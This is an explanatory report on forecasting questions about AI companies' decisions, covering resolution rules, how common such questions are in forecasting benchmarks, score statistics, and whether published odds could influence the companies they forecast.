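# Forecasting questions about AI developers, model releases and benchmark scores

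## Questions that AI companies can answer by their own decisions

In early 2026 Metaculus, a website that gathers forecasts of public events, held a tournament for forecasting programs built on language models. It cited as typical the question of whether OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, would file an initial registration statement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before March 15, 2026. A company files this document, known as Form S-1, before it first sells shares to the public. Other questions in the tournament concerned Tesla's deliveries, the price of gasoline and how March 2026 would rank among the warmest Marches on record.

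An *AI-developer question* is a forecasting question whose answer depends largely on what an AI company decides or does. Nobody could control how warm March would be, but OpenAI's executives could settle their question by sending or withholding the paperwork, and they could read any public forecasts before deciding. Many other questions about AI companies are similar, such as when a new model will come out.

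### The parts of a question

The S-1 question names an event and sets a deadline of March 15. It also needs *resolution criteria* and a *resolution source*. The criteria are the written rules that determine which outcome counts as yes, no or a given number. The source is the page, filing or announcement where the platform looks up the answer. For an S-1, the obvious source is EDGAR, the SEC's public database. But a company can file confidentially at first, so the criteria have to specify whether a confidential filing counts.

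Platforms differ on whether a confidential filing counts. Polymarket, where people bet real money on events, ran a market on an OpenAI filing, and the market-data site Struct reproduces the rules. A confidential filing counted if OpenAI confirmed it or if credible news reports agreed that it had happened. Both the filing and its confirmation had to come before the deadline. An earlier question on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, was stricter. *Will OpenAI file for an IPO or direct listing with the SEC*, which had a deadline of September 30, 2025, accepted only a document that was publicly available on EDGAR.

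The difference mattered in June 2026, when OpenAI announced that it had filed confidentially. OpenAI said it was announcing the filing because it assumed the news would get out anyway (Fortune, 2026). The announcement was enough for a Yes under Polymarket's rules, but the same filing would have been a No under Manifold's rules with the date moved forward. Under Polymarket's rules, OpenAI also controlled both when it filed and when it told people. The company could have produced a No by filing before a deadline and keeping quiet until after it, as long as no reporter reported the filing before the deadline.

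(The answer to the tournament's own question was No. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Is Preparing to File for an IPO in the Coming Weeks* (2026) appeared on May 20, more than two months after the deadline.)

Sometimes the company writes the resolution source itself. In a 2024 bot tournament, the Metaculus question *Before October 1, 2024, will OpenAI announce on the news section* depended on whether OpenAI would post on its own website that it planned to list on the stock market. It resolved No. Only such a post could have resolved it Yes, so a leaked board memo about a listing would not have counted.

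### Four kinds, and who decides them

Forecasting questions about AI developers mostly concern release dates, benchmark scores, funding and policy positions, and companies have more control over some of these answers than others.

AI companies have the most control over questions about release dates. A hypothetical but typical example is "Will OpenAI release a new flagship model before April 1, 2027?" OpenAI's managers choose the date, although a failed test or a regulator can take that choice away. They also choose the form of the release, so the resolution criteria have to specify whether a preview for a few hundred customers counts.

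A benchmark is a fixed test or ranking that developers use to compare models. A forecasting question might ask which company will be first on January 31, 2027 on Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes between anonymous answers. Companies can't control the votes, but they decide which model to enter, when to enter it, and whether to hold back a stronger one.

OpenAI can call off its own stock market listing without anyone's agreement, although investors set the price and the SEC has to process it. FutureSearch, a company that sells AI-made forecasts, has published a forecast for the first day on which OpenAI's shares will trade, with a median of October 20, 2027. Over a weekend in September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company was pausing its plans to go public, as Barmann (2026) reported in *OpenAI Won't Go Public This Year Amid Rising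 Fears About AI*. Good Judgment Open's question *Will shares of OpenAI trade publicly before 1 January 2027?* (2025) had then been open for almost eleven months. Its criteria covered alternatives to an ordinary offering and excluded trading in tokens and derivatives, but Altman's announcement affected the odds more than any of these details did.

Policy positions are what a company commits itself to or refuses to do. For example, a question might ask whether Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, will publish a revised safety policy by some date. The company decides this alone and can do so in an afternoon. Policy questions that depend on a government's decision don't belong in this category. In the spring tournament, Metaculus also asked whether Anthropic would be a designated supply chain risk on May 1, 2026 (it resolved Yes). The US government makes that designation, and Anthropic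 can influence it only through conduct that officials may react to.

### How people and programs make forecasts

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed sum, usually a dollar, if an event happens. A price of 30 cents on a one-dollar contract is a forecast of about 30 percent. Anyone who thinks the true chance is higher can buy and expect a profit. This pulls the price toward what informed traders believe, but a market may have too few of them for this to work. When Struct recorded Polymarket's market on the OpenAI filing, 34 traders had traded about $4,000 in it.

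In forecasting tournaments, participants submit probabilities instead of trading, and the organizer scores the forecasts once the answer is known. For ordinary questions, Metaculus shows readers the community prediction, a median of all forecasts that gives more weight to recent ones.

A growing share of the participants are language models. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, describes the usual design, in which a general model such as ChatGPT or Claude runs inside a program that takes it through a long research process and controls when it sends out helper agents. Alexander asked FutureSearch's system how likely it was that the rate of respiratory infections in the US would halve by 2040. Within five minutes, and for $8, it answered 7 percent and cited 212 sources. A rival system gave 8.8 percent, and a human forecaster with a strong record gave 5 to 10 percent. The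 bots that Metaculus runs itself are simpler. They search the news, work through a prompt of about thirty lines, make five forecasts and submit a combination of them.

The most common way to grade a yes-or-no forecast is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Manifold's question about an OpenAI filing by September 2025 was at 13 percent at one point. OpenAI did not file by then, so that forecast scores 0.13², or about 0.017. If OpenAI had filed, it would have scored (0.13 − 1)², or about 0.76. A forecast of 50 percent always scores 0.25.

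The score has a useful property. Write *p* for the forecast and *q* for the true chance of the event. The expected Brier score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The second term on the right does not contain *p*, so the forecaster does best by stating the true chance, which makes the first term zero. This assumes that announcing *p* does not change *q*.

### Programs that learn from the outcome

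Most of the systems just described are ordinary models set up to research questions well. An *outcome-trained forecaster* is a language model whose developer has also trained it by rewarding forecasts that score well once the answer is known. The model states a probability, and the training program compares it with what happened and adjusts the model to make high-scoring forecasts more likely. The developer can use *resolved questions*, whose answers were already settled when the model made its forecast but are missing from what the model has read, or *live questions*, which are still open at that point. The forecast could affect the answer only if the question is live.

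AI forecasters of all kinds are now about as good as professionals on tournament questions. Metaculus compares a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten "Pros", people it selects for their forecasting records. For an event that happens, the head-to-head score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability to the Pros'. If the bots said 60 percent and the Pros said 50 percent, the bots would score about +18, where zero means the teams are equal.

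In the second quarter of 2025 the bots averaged −20.03, meaning that the probability they gave to what actually happened was typically about 18 percent lower than the Pros'. In spring 2026 they averaged −1.25 over 99 shared questions, or about 1 percent lower, with a confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. The Pros did better on 64 percent of those questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the gap had narrowed to 0.26 points by summer, far too small to tell the teams apart. Individual Pros still have an edge, but it is shrinking fast. Nine of the ten beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer.

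In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar conclusion about a separate test in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Superforecasters are people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a firm whose business is human forecasting, objected that nobody had checked whether the leading systems make their own forecasts or merely pass on market prices. The Metaculus comparison partly answers this objection, because the organizers hid the Pros' forecasts from the bots. But a bot could still have found a betting price on the open web, and for a question like the one about OpenAI's S-1, one was available.

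### Forecasts that change their own answers

Machine learning researchers call a prediction that influences what it predicts a *performative prediction*. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) reviews the field and gives an example from banking. A bank's model rates an applicant as likely to default, so the bank charges a high interest rate, and the higher payments push the applicant into default. This forecast is *self-fulfilling*, which means that publishing it or acting on it makes the predicted event more likely. A *self-defeating* forecast makes the event less likely. For example, some hospitals use models to predict which patients will soon be back after discharge, and the staff give those patients extra care, so fewer of them come back.

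A published forecast could make an AI company either more or less likely to launch a model on the predicted date. Managers who read that outsiders give a June launch a 90 percent chance might decide they can no longer delay it. If they wanted the launch to be a surprise, they might change the date instead. Both stories are easy to make up, which is a reason to doubt them until someone finds a real case.

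The *exposure* of a question is how far a published forecast could change its answer, and it can be judged in advance. Suppose a company would have a 55 percent chance of releasing a model by June if the public forecast stood at 10 percent, and a 75 percent chance if it stood at 90 percent. The forecast can then shift the chance of a release by up to 20 points, so *q* in the formula above is no longer fixed. *Influence* occurs when the forecast actually changes the outcome. A highly exposed question may still resolve exactly as it would have if nobody had forecast it.

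A forecast of whether an earthquake of magnitude 7 or more will strike Japan before the end of 2027 can't affect the outcome, even if millions of people read it and respond by reinforcing buildings or leaving town. (It could affect how many people the earthquake kills, since reinforced buildings save lives.) A forecast about an AI developer may have few readers, but some of them may work at the company whose decisions determine the answer.

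Even so, exposure depends on where and when a forecast appears as well as on the subject. In the spring tournament, Metaculus opened a new question every two hours and closed it after ninety minutes. A probability that a bot submitted on OpenAI's S-1 in that time is unlikely to have reached anyone who was deciding about the filing. But Metaculus draws some of its tournament questions from its public site, where the community's forecast can be visible for months, so a question with the same wording can have much more exposure there.

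Whether this deserves attention depends on how common questions about AI developers are among those that developers use to test and train AI forecasters, and on whether forecasts change what the companies do. If the questions are rare, their peculiarities will have little effect on results that come mostly from questions about other topics, such as elections and gasoline prices. If they are common but no company ever acts on a forecast, they are ordinary questions about an unusually secretive industry.

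## How many forecasting questions concern AI developers

Questions about AI developers are a small minority in the general-purpose question sets that researchers use to test AI forecasters. Researchers usually publish question counts by topic but rarely give AI companies their own category, so the closest available figure is the share of questions about science and technology. Where science and technology is a separate category, it makes up about 1 to 14 percent of the set and never ranks higher than third among the topics.

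### Counts by topic

Two of the question sets come from Metaculus's bot tournaments. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) tested twelve language models on 334 questions from July to September 2024 and 130 from October and November. Murphy (2026) used 113 yes-or-no questions from the spring 2025 tournament in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*.

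Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026) assembled a much larger collection in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, with 11,355 resolved questions from Metaculus and Polymarket and another 3,208 from Kalshi, a US exchange where people bet real money on events.

Language models wrote most or all of the questions in two newer sets. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) used news articles to generate 1,000 questions about quantities. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) compiled 287 questions as they would have looked on July 1, 2026. AI agents wrote 254 of them, and the other 33 came from Polymarket.

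| Set | Where the questions come from | Category | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu, main set | Metaculus, July–September 2024 | Science & Tech | 45 of 334 | 13.5% |
| Lu, second set | Metaculus, October–December 2024 | Science & Tech | 18 of 130 | 13.8% |
| Murphy | Metaculus, April–June 2025 | Science & Technology | 6 of 113 | 5.3% |
| Dai and colleagues | Metaculus, resolved by January 2026 | Science & Tech | 304 of 4,229 | 7.2% |
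| Dai and colleagues | Polymarket, resolved by January 2026 | Science & Tech | 185 of 7,126 | 2.6% |
| Dai and colleagues | Kalshi, resolved after August 2025 | Science and Technology | 39 of 3,208 | 1.2% |
| Qin and Andriushchenko | News articles, September 2025–January 2026 | Business, Finance & Technology | 258 of 1,000 | 25.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | Calendars, news and Polymarket, July 2026 | Technology | 27 of 287 | 9.4% |

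Metaculus has a larger share of technology questions than the betting sites do. In the combined Metaculus and Polymarket set the share is 4.3 percent (489 questions), but it is almost three times as high on Metaculus as on Polymarket. The true gap is probably wider, because Dai and colleagues removed sports, cryptocurrency and weather questions from the Polymarket data before counting. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study that found a similar pattern. According to that study, Metaculus has too many questions about technology, Polymarket about cryptocurrency prices, Kalshi about sports, and Manifold about its users' personal lives, and all four have too many about US politics.

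The share of Metaculus tournament questions about technology seems to have fallen from about 14 percent in 2024 to 5 percent in 2025, but the two papers categorized questions differently. Murphy had a "Business & Industry" category, with 16 questions, and Lu did not, so it may have included some questions that Lu would have counted as technology. A language model assigned the labels in both papers.

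In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) grouped 1,499 machine-written questions into twelve clusters by the similarity of their text. None of the clusters is about AI, and the closest is a group of 58 questions on commercial space launches. Some AI questions may be in other clusters, such as the 337 questions on regulatory and policy actions, but a large number of them would probably have formed their own cluster.

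ForecastBench, the test on which the Forecasting Research Institute reported parity with superforecasters, has even less room for questions about AI developers. It releases 500 questions every two weeks, half of them from fixed data sources. In the two batches that Murphy analyzed, this half concerned stock prices, economic statistics, temperatures at French weather stations, armed conflict, and facts from Wikipedia such as chess rankings. AI companies don't decide any of these outcomes, though they can influence their own share prices. Questions about AI developers' decisions can therefore appear only in the other half, which comes from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

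### What the categories leave out

A technology category includes questions about many things besides AI companies. Murphy's example from "Science & Technology" is whether the website of Starlink, the satellite internet provider, would list Lesotho as having service.

The categories also leave out questions about AI developers that are placed under another heading. Lu's "Economics & Finance" category includes a question about Tesla's share price and others about whether particular companies would file for bankruptcy. A question about OpenAI's stock market listing or a funding round would most likely go there too.

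Counting every question in the technology and economic categories gives a rough ceiling on the share about AI developers. For the Metaculus and Polymarket questions together, the ceiling is 2,449 of 11,355, or 22 percent, while politics and governance accounts for 54 percent. For Murphy's 113 questions, technology, business and financial markets total 24, or 21 percent, while domestic politics accounts for 31 percent. These ceilings count every business question as one about an AI developer, including one on whether Uber would operate in the Turks and Caicos Islands. Lu's ceiling is higher, at 38 percent, but much of that is questions about inflation and unemployment.

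The 25.8 percent in Qin and Andriushchenko's set is also an upper bound, because their category combines business, finance and technology. Their set contains only questions with numerical answers, so it could include how much money Anthropic will raise, but not whether Anthropic will release a model by June. Chandak and colleagues instead discarded questions with numerical answers, which allows "Which company will release…?" but excludes questions whose answer is a benchmark score.

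None of the papers gives a direct count of questions about AI developers. A count would be better than any of these bounds, and it is possible because Murphy links to a public list of the 113 questions and Wang and colleagues have released theirs. It would require a rule, such as including a question only if an AI company, acting alone, could have changed the answer before the deadline. That rule would include most questions about who leads Arena and exclude questions whose answers a government decides. A few percent is a reasonable guess for the general sets, since only part of the technology category and a small part of the economic categories concern AI companies.

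However, AI-developer questions dominate question sets devoted to AI progress almost by definition, because someone who wants to forecast AI will ask when the next models will come out, how they will score and how much money their developers will earn. Anyone who mostly reads forecasts about AI will see these questions constantly, which may be why they seem to be among the most common forecasting questions overall.

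### How much money people bet on them

Dan Schwarz, who runs FutureSearch and is a former chief technology officer of Metaculus, examined about 194,000 markets on Kalshi and Polymarket for a 2026 essay in Asterisk. Most of them dated from January 2024 to early March 2026. He found "some dozens" that tracked AI, with $25 million in volume on which lab would have the top model on a certain date. Even a hundred such markets would be about one in 2,000 of those he examined.

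The two sites together handle billions of dollars a month. Sports make up roughly 90 percent of Kalshi's volume, and sports, cryptocurrency prices and elections make up more than 80 percent of Polymarket's. Almost any serious topic looks tiny beside sports, so a fairer comparison may be with the markets that Schwarz picked out as possibly useful to people other than gamblers. Those markets, which covered risks, policy, the meaning of current events and whether leaders would keep their word, had about $6.6 billion in volume. The $25 million on AI is about 0.4 percent of that.

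Individual AI markets are not especially small, though. If there were fifty of them, they averaged half a million dollars each, while the median market on risks such as wars and bank failures had $82,000. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because a few very popular markets can pull up an average. Polymarket's market on the OpenAI filing had only about $4,000, so bettors seem more interested in which company has the best model than in which has filed its paperwork.

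### Where the questions come from

Tournament organizers want questions that resolve soon. Metaculus opened the 113 questions in the spring 2025 tournament between April 22 and June 15 and needed every answer by July 1. In Lu's data, questions resolved an average of 38 days after a forecast.

AI companies release models and change their plans so often that even a question about the next month can be hard to forecast. By contrast, Murphy's ForecastBench sample had 20 questions on whether researchers would develop a vaccine for some disease within one to three months, and all of them resolved No, as almost anyone would have predicted. The answers to questions about AI companies are also easy to look up, because the companies announce their launches and Arena publishes its rankings. Kalshi uses Arena to settle a market called "Best AIs this week?" Schwarz considers a week too short to help anyone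 make a real decision, and concludes that the exchanges list such markets to serve bettors.

Question writers' own interests also affect which topics they cover, which probably helps explain why Metaculus leans toward technology. But language models can now write questions in bulk, and the topics of those questions depend on the source text. Chandak and colleagues started with about 248,000 articles from Forbes, CNN, Hindustan Times, Deutsche Welle and the Irish Times. One model read each article and wrote up to three questions that the article answered. A second model rejected faulty questions, chose the best one from each article and removed wording that gave the answer away. Of about 745,000 drafts, 52,183 remained. If business reporters write a lot about OpenAI, a process like this will produce many questions about OpenAI.

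Writing questions from news articles also favors events that happened. A launch in June leads to articles, which are then used to write questions about whether or when the launch would happen. If a company cancels a model it never announced, no reporter writes about it and no question appears. A forecaster that learned from such a set could overestimate how reliably AI companies deliver.

Bosse and colleagues avoided this by writing their questions before the outcomes were known. In the autumn of 2025, they gave AI agents 2,000 news articles and a revenue forecast for each of 500 large listed companies. The agents used these texts and web searches to draft 14,073 questions about the rest of the year. Other agents then graded the drafts for quality and clarity, and the researchers kept only those with top marks. The starting texts affected which AI companies could appear in the questions.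 Microsoft and Alphabet were on the list of companies, but OpenAI and Anthropic were not publicly traded and could appear only through the news articles.

Machine-written questions are not noticeably worse than human ones. Bosse and colleagues estimate from a check of 100 questions that about 4 percent of their machine-written questions were too flawed to resolve, compared with about 8 percent historically on Metaculus. The supply of questions about AI companies therefore no longer depends on how many people are willing to write them.

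Wang and colleagues combined several of these sources. Their agents searched news and event calendars from before July 1, 2026 for pending events, including product launches, and the team added questions from Polymarket in their original wording. One example is "Will GPT-6 be released by September 30, 2026?" Two of the models they later tested were versions of GPT-6. Of their 27 technology questions, 21 resolved Yes, the highest rate of the nine topics. They suggest that technology questions are often about whether an announced event, such as a model release, will go ahead as planned.

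### Templates and leaderboards

Question writers can also fill in the blanks of a template. Wang and colleagues used one for the quarterly earnings of 45 companies, filling in each company's name and a threshold.

One leaderboard can supply many forecasting questions. For example, "Which company will be first on Arena at the end of January?" can also be asked about second or third place, and about any other month. If the leaderboard has two settings, such as rankings with and without a correction for the style of the answers, the number of questions doubles. Three places, twelve months and two settings make 72 questions a year. A betting exchange can turn each question into a group of yes-or-no contracts, one for each company, so six companies would give 432 contracts a year about one web page.

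The number of questions can therefore change with the format alone. Dai and colleagues kept one randomly chosen contract from each group on Kalshi, which is one reason their technology count there is so low. If they had kept every contract, any leaderboard market in their data would have counted several times.

### One launch, many answers

Questions from the same template are also less informative than their number suggests, because one event can settle many of them. Suppose that company A may launch a new model in September, while company B leads Arena. A forecaster faces ten questions:

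- whether A will launch the model before October 1, and whether it will publish a safety report on it by then;
- whether A will be first on Arena on September 30, whether B will still be first, and whether B will be second;
- the same three questions about Arena's other setting;
- whether any model will pass a certain Arena score by September 30, and whether A will pass 90 percent on a certain mathematics test.

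For simplicity, assume that the launch would put A first and B second and would decide all the other questions. The forecaster gives the launch a 30 percent chance, so to be consistent it puts 30 percent on every outcome that requires the launch and 70 percent on B staying first.

Each of these forecasts has a Brier score of 0.49 if A launches and 0.09 if it does not, so the average over the ten questions must also be one of those two values. The question about B staying first has the opposite answer from the others, but it gets the same score.

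For ten unrelated questions, each with a true chance of 30 percent, the expected average score is also 0.21, but good and bad luck mostly cancel out. The average falls between 0.17 and 0.25 about 70 percent of the time. With the ten questions about A, a single launch determines whether a perfectly calibrated forecaster scores very well or very badly.

Statisticians describe the loss with an *effective sample size*, the number of independent questions that would give an equally reliable average. If each of *n* scores has the same variance σ², and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

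(σ²/*n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

For independent questions, ρ is zero and the variance is σ²/*n*. The effective sample size is therefore

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

In the example, ρ is 1, so the ten questions are worth one independent question. Real launches are less decisive, since A's model might disappoint the voters on Arena. With ρ at 0.5, ten questions are worth 1.8 independent ones. A set of thirty questions, ten on each of three separate launches, would be worth between five and six. If a developer reported that its forecaster did well on those thirty questions, the forecaster might only have been lucky about the timing of two or three launches.

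ForecastBench's weather questions have a similar problem. In Murphy's sample, the questions about French temperatures cover 29 stations, and the average correlation between temperatures at two stations is 0.93. If the forecast scores were as closely correlated, all 29 stations would provide only as much information as about 1.07 independent questions. The scores are probably less correlated, because each question has its own threshold. Murphy also points out that the sample's 400 questions include only 355 distinct ones, since some appear in both batches.

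Researchers limit the repetition in several ways. In an earlier set of 300 Polymarket questions, Wang and colleagues allowed at most one question per event and one per template. Chandak and colleagues kept one question per article, but five articles about the same launch could still produce five questions. Bosse and colleagues removed duplicates by comparing the questions' text. They then had a language model rate random pairs from the same cluster, and it rated only 2 percent of them "quite similar".

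Comparing the text of questions can still miss that they depend on the same launch. "Will A release a new model before October 1?" and "Will B be first on Arena on September 30?" name different companies and events, so they would pass as distinct, even though A's release could affect B's rank. To calculate an accurate margin of error, a researcher would have to group the questions by the launch they depend on and treat each group as a unit.

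## How a forecast can reach a developer's staff and decisions

Staff at an AI company can read a public forecast of what their company will do, but reading it is only one step toward changing the outcome. For a forecast to influence the answer to its own question:

1. someone has to produce it;
2. someone at the company has to see it;
3. it has to change what that person believes or stands to gain;
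4. the company has to decide something different as a result;
5. the new decision has to change the answer under the resolution criteria.

The forecasts exist, and some staff certainly see them. There is very little evidence about the later steps.

### Odds that staff can see

Some employees of AI companies follow the betting odds closely. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* says that OpenAI fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets and reminded the others that its rules forbid this. Managers know about the markets too. In December 2025 The Information reported that more companies were making sure their rules on confidential information covered prediction markets. The sums are large enough to notice, with nearly $10 million bet on OpenAI's latest model according to Drew's *When Will We Reach AGI—And Other Prediction Market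 Bets*. Bloomberg Government's *Prediction Market Bets Amplify Rumor-Fueled Risks for Companies* (2026) describes the reputational and legal questions facing the subjects of such bets, which may give managers another reason to watch the markets.

None of this shows that the people who choose launch dates look at the odds. A lawyer can add Polymarket to the trading policy without checking its odds for the next model, and an employee who bets may have no say in the schedule.

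Press reports carry the odds to people who never visit a betting site. At the end of 2025 Kubinec, in *Prediction markets*, told readers of the newsletter The Deep View that bettors gave GPT-6 a 49 percent chance of launching by the end of June 2026. They gave OpenAI a 33 percent chance of listing its shares by the end of that year. The newsletter says it has an audience of 450,000, and it would be surprising if nobody at OpenAI were among them. (GPT-6 was still unreleased on July 1.)

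Schwarz, in Asterisk, thinks professionals benefit from market forecasts of wars and other risks mainly through the press. But he has not seen news sites report a story that came from a prediction market. A story has to be big before it attracts enough traders to produce a useful price. If the same is true of AI companies, the press will mostly repeat odds on launches that are already widely discussed.

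### Donations to forecasting tournaments

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have a more direct connection to forecasting. Metaculus helps entrants in its bot tournaments pay for language models and searches, partly with donations from these companies. Bot makers apply for model credits, and before the summer 2026 season Metaculus expected to ask them to use fewer OpenAI credits, because these had run out faster than the others. Each season of the main tournament has $50,000 in prizes and 300 to 500 questions. The spring questions included some about OpenAI's S-1 and Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk. A bot could therefore use Claude credits paid for by Anthropic to forecast what would happen to Anthropic.

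The donations show that somebody at each company knows about the tournaments and thinks they are worth supporting. The most likely motive is publicity, because the tournaments compare the companies' models and a good result makes a company look good. Metaculus does not describe any role for the donors in choosing questions, and there is no sign that they use the forecasts in their planning.

A donor could in theory settle a question in its own model's favor, but it would gain too little to influence a major business decision. Suppose a bot gave a 30 percent chance that the company would file for a stock market listing. Over 400 questions, the company's choice to file or not would change the bot's average Brier score by 0.001.

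### What leaders could learn from outsiders

The best reason to expect forecasts not to influence a company's decisions is that its leaders know far more about its plans than any outsider. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports on a worry inside two companies about models the public has never used. Outside forecasters may not know that a particular model exists. They also can't test these models or hear the arguments about them, though the test results or the arguments could determine whether a launch goes ahead.

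The people who set the odds are not especially well informed. Kubinec points out that Polymarket and Kalshi advertise heavily to ordinary bettors, who are unlikely to know anything private about OpenAI's plans. At the end of 2025, these bettors gave Anthropic a 36 percent chance of being bought by another company within a year, which Kubinec took as a sign that the markets were not very rational. Schwarz thinks the AI markets are not good enough to help even a firm choosing a supplier or an official choosing a regulation. Such firms and officials know much less about an AI developer than its own executives do.

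OpenAI's behavior in 2025 fits this view. Bettors favored Google's Gemini models well before Gemini 3 came out, according to Kubinec, but Altman declared a "code red" in response to the release itself. Bettors also gave OpenAI only a 24 percent chance of dropping its non-profit structure, and the company's restructuring surprised them. These cases are weak evidence, because nobody knows what OpenAI would have done without the odds.

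However, leaders' inside knowledge covers their own plans, not their rivals'. If the forecast odds of a Google launch in May jumped to 80 percent, OpenAI might bring its own launch forward, changing the answer to a question about OpenAI's launch date.

Leaders can also learn from the odds what other people expect, even when they know more than the bettors. If bettors expect a launch in June and a manager knows the model won't be ready until August, the manager learns from the odds that August will look late to customers and investors, which is a reason to hurry.

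Alexander mentions that Google DeepMind used superforecasters to predict the risks of one of its models, which is the closest thing to a documented case of an AI developer using outside forecasts. The superforecasters didn't predict a launch date, and Alexander doesn't say whether their forecasts changed any decision. No AI company is known to have moved a launch because of public odds.

People who take forecasts seriously don't always act on them. Schwarz cancelled a trip in February 2020 after learning about COVID-19 from Metaculus, and avoided being stranded. But a personal trip is easy to change. Alexander had more at stake when asking two AI forecasters how likely the US and China were to sign a treaty to slow down AI, because the movement Alexander belongs to had put money and energy into getting one. The forecasts were 1 percent and 2.2 percent. Alexander admits to an "uh oh" moment,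 but decided the question was probably outside what AI forecasters are good at and did not give up on the treaty.

A planned launch is more like the treaty than the trip, since many people have already committed to it. Organizations in general seem slow to respond to forecasts. Schwarz says Metaculus's forecasts have been well calibrated for more than ten years but have had very little effect on institutions.

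### When a changed decision changes the answer

Suppose a forecast persuades a company to launch a week early. This changes the answer to whether the launch will happen by June 30 only if the company had planned to launch in the first week of July. If the planned date was equally likely to be in any of 13 weeks around the deadline, the chance of this is 1 in 13, or about 8 percent. A question about the exact launch date is more sensitive, because any change of date changes its answer.

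The chances of all the steps have to be multiplied together. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that someone with a say in the date sees the forecast, a 20 percent chance that it then changes what this person thinks or wants, and a 20 percent chance that the company moves the launch by a week as a result. The chance of a different answer to the June 30 question is

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/13 ≈ 0.0015,

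or about 1 in 650. The numbers are invented, but any series of unlikely steps will give a small result. For a forecast to shift the chance of a launch by 20 points, nearly every step would have to be likely.

The calculation also assumes that one reader sees the forecast once. A price that stays online for months has many more chances to reach someone, and so does a chatbot that a manager consults every day.

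### Forecasts inside a chatbot's advice

Chatbots often give forecasts to people who haven't asked for them. Schwarz calls these implicit forecasts. For example, a manager might ask Claude whether to book a hall for a launch event in June, and Claude might suggest keeping a date in September free as well. This advice depends on a forecast that the launch could be late but contains no probability, so nobody can score it later.

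Alexander expects sensible businesses and their investors to ask AI forecasters how much money a new project will make before it starts. People may also accept a figure like 11 percent more readily from a machine than from a human expert, because science fiction has taught them to imagine AI thinking that way. But Alexander often sees well-informed people post opinions that an AI could immediately have told them were false, and some of these people are building that AI.

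In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested whether the biases of AI forecasts spread to human ones. Spiro first gave 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus to three models from different companies, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models tended to be wrong about the same questions and in the same direction, with an average correlation of 0.77 between two models' errors. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3. By the formula for effective sample size, three such models provide about as much information as 1.2 independent ones (Spiro reports 1.3). Checking one chatbot's answer against another's therefore gives a manager little protection against mistakes that both make.

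To see whether people had picked up these mistakes, Spiro used 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch on November 30, 2022. For each question, Spiro measured how far the community's forecast had moved between the start of that month and the start of February 2023. If people were copying AI, their forecasts should have moved toward the models' forecasts. But they could also have moved that way because both people and models were getting closer to the truth. Spiro separated the two explanations with a regression:

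Δ = β₀ + β₁*R* + β₂*D* + ε

Here Δ is the change in the community's forecast, *R* is the outcome minus the earlier community forecast, *D* is the models' forecast minus the earlier community forecast, and ε is the remaining error. If AI had influenced people, β₂ would be positive.

The community's forecasts moved toward the models' (correlation 0.20), but movement toward the truth was enough to explain this. The estimate of β₂ was 0.023 (95 percent confidence interval −0.027 to 0.073), which means that when the models' forecast was 40 points above the community's, the community's forecast ended about 0.9 points higher than it otherwise would have. The true figure could easily be zero, or as much as 2.9 points. Spiro calculated that the test had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size observed, and that a reliable answer would need about 500 questions.

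The dates are a bigger problem than the number of questions. The second forecast was made two months after ChatGPT's launch, when few people can have been using it for forecasting. Spiro also measured influence using models that nobody could consult at the time. The study is therefore weak evidence about people who now use chatbots every day, and it didn't include decisions.

Spiro also checked whether the kinds of mistakes people made changed after ChatGPT's launch. On technology questions that resolved before the launch, the community overestimated the chance of a Yes by 25 points on average, exactly as the models did. On those that resolved afterward, it underestimated the chance by 8 points. Copying the models would have produced the opposite result, but there were only 24 technology questions, and only 8 of them resolved after the launch.

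### Staff who ask their own company's model

Employees of AI companies use their companies' models heavily. Fast Company's *Anthropic’s office is surprisingly AI-first, even for an AI company* reports that Anthropic's employees rely on Claude for most of their daily work. In a survey by Anthropic, employees said they used Claude in 60 percent of their work, most often to fix errors in code and to understand existing code. OpenAI says that AI has become part of the infrastructure for work and now shapes "daily decisions". According to Agarwal (2026), *Sam Altman chalks up unusual succession plan for ChatGPT parent OpenAI*, Altman has said that he eventually wants to hand over the leadership of OpenAI to an AI.

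Some of this work takes place just before a launch. *How Anthropic employees use Claude Tag* (Todorova, 2026) describes a version of Claude that employees can call into their workplace chats. Claude drafted a two-page document about a new feature for customers, found about 24 accounts that had asked for another feature, and checked marketing material for legal problems, which now takes 30 minutes instead of a day or longer. In another task, Claude read a week of internal messages and listed 23 open product problems and 14 resolved ones. When an employee asked it to check its work, it found 15 more.

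The list of problems shows how a model can affect a forecast, although none of these examples is one. A manager who read only the first version would have thought the products were in better shape than they were and might have been too optimistic about the next launch date.

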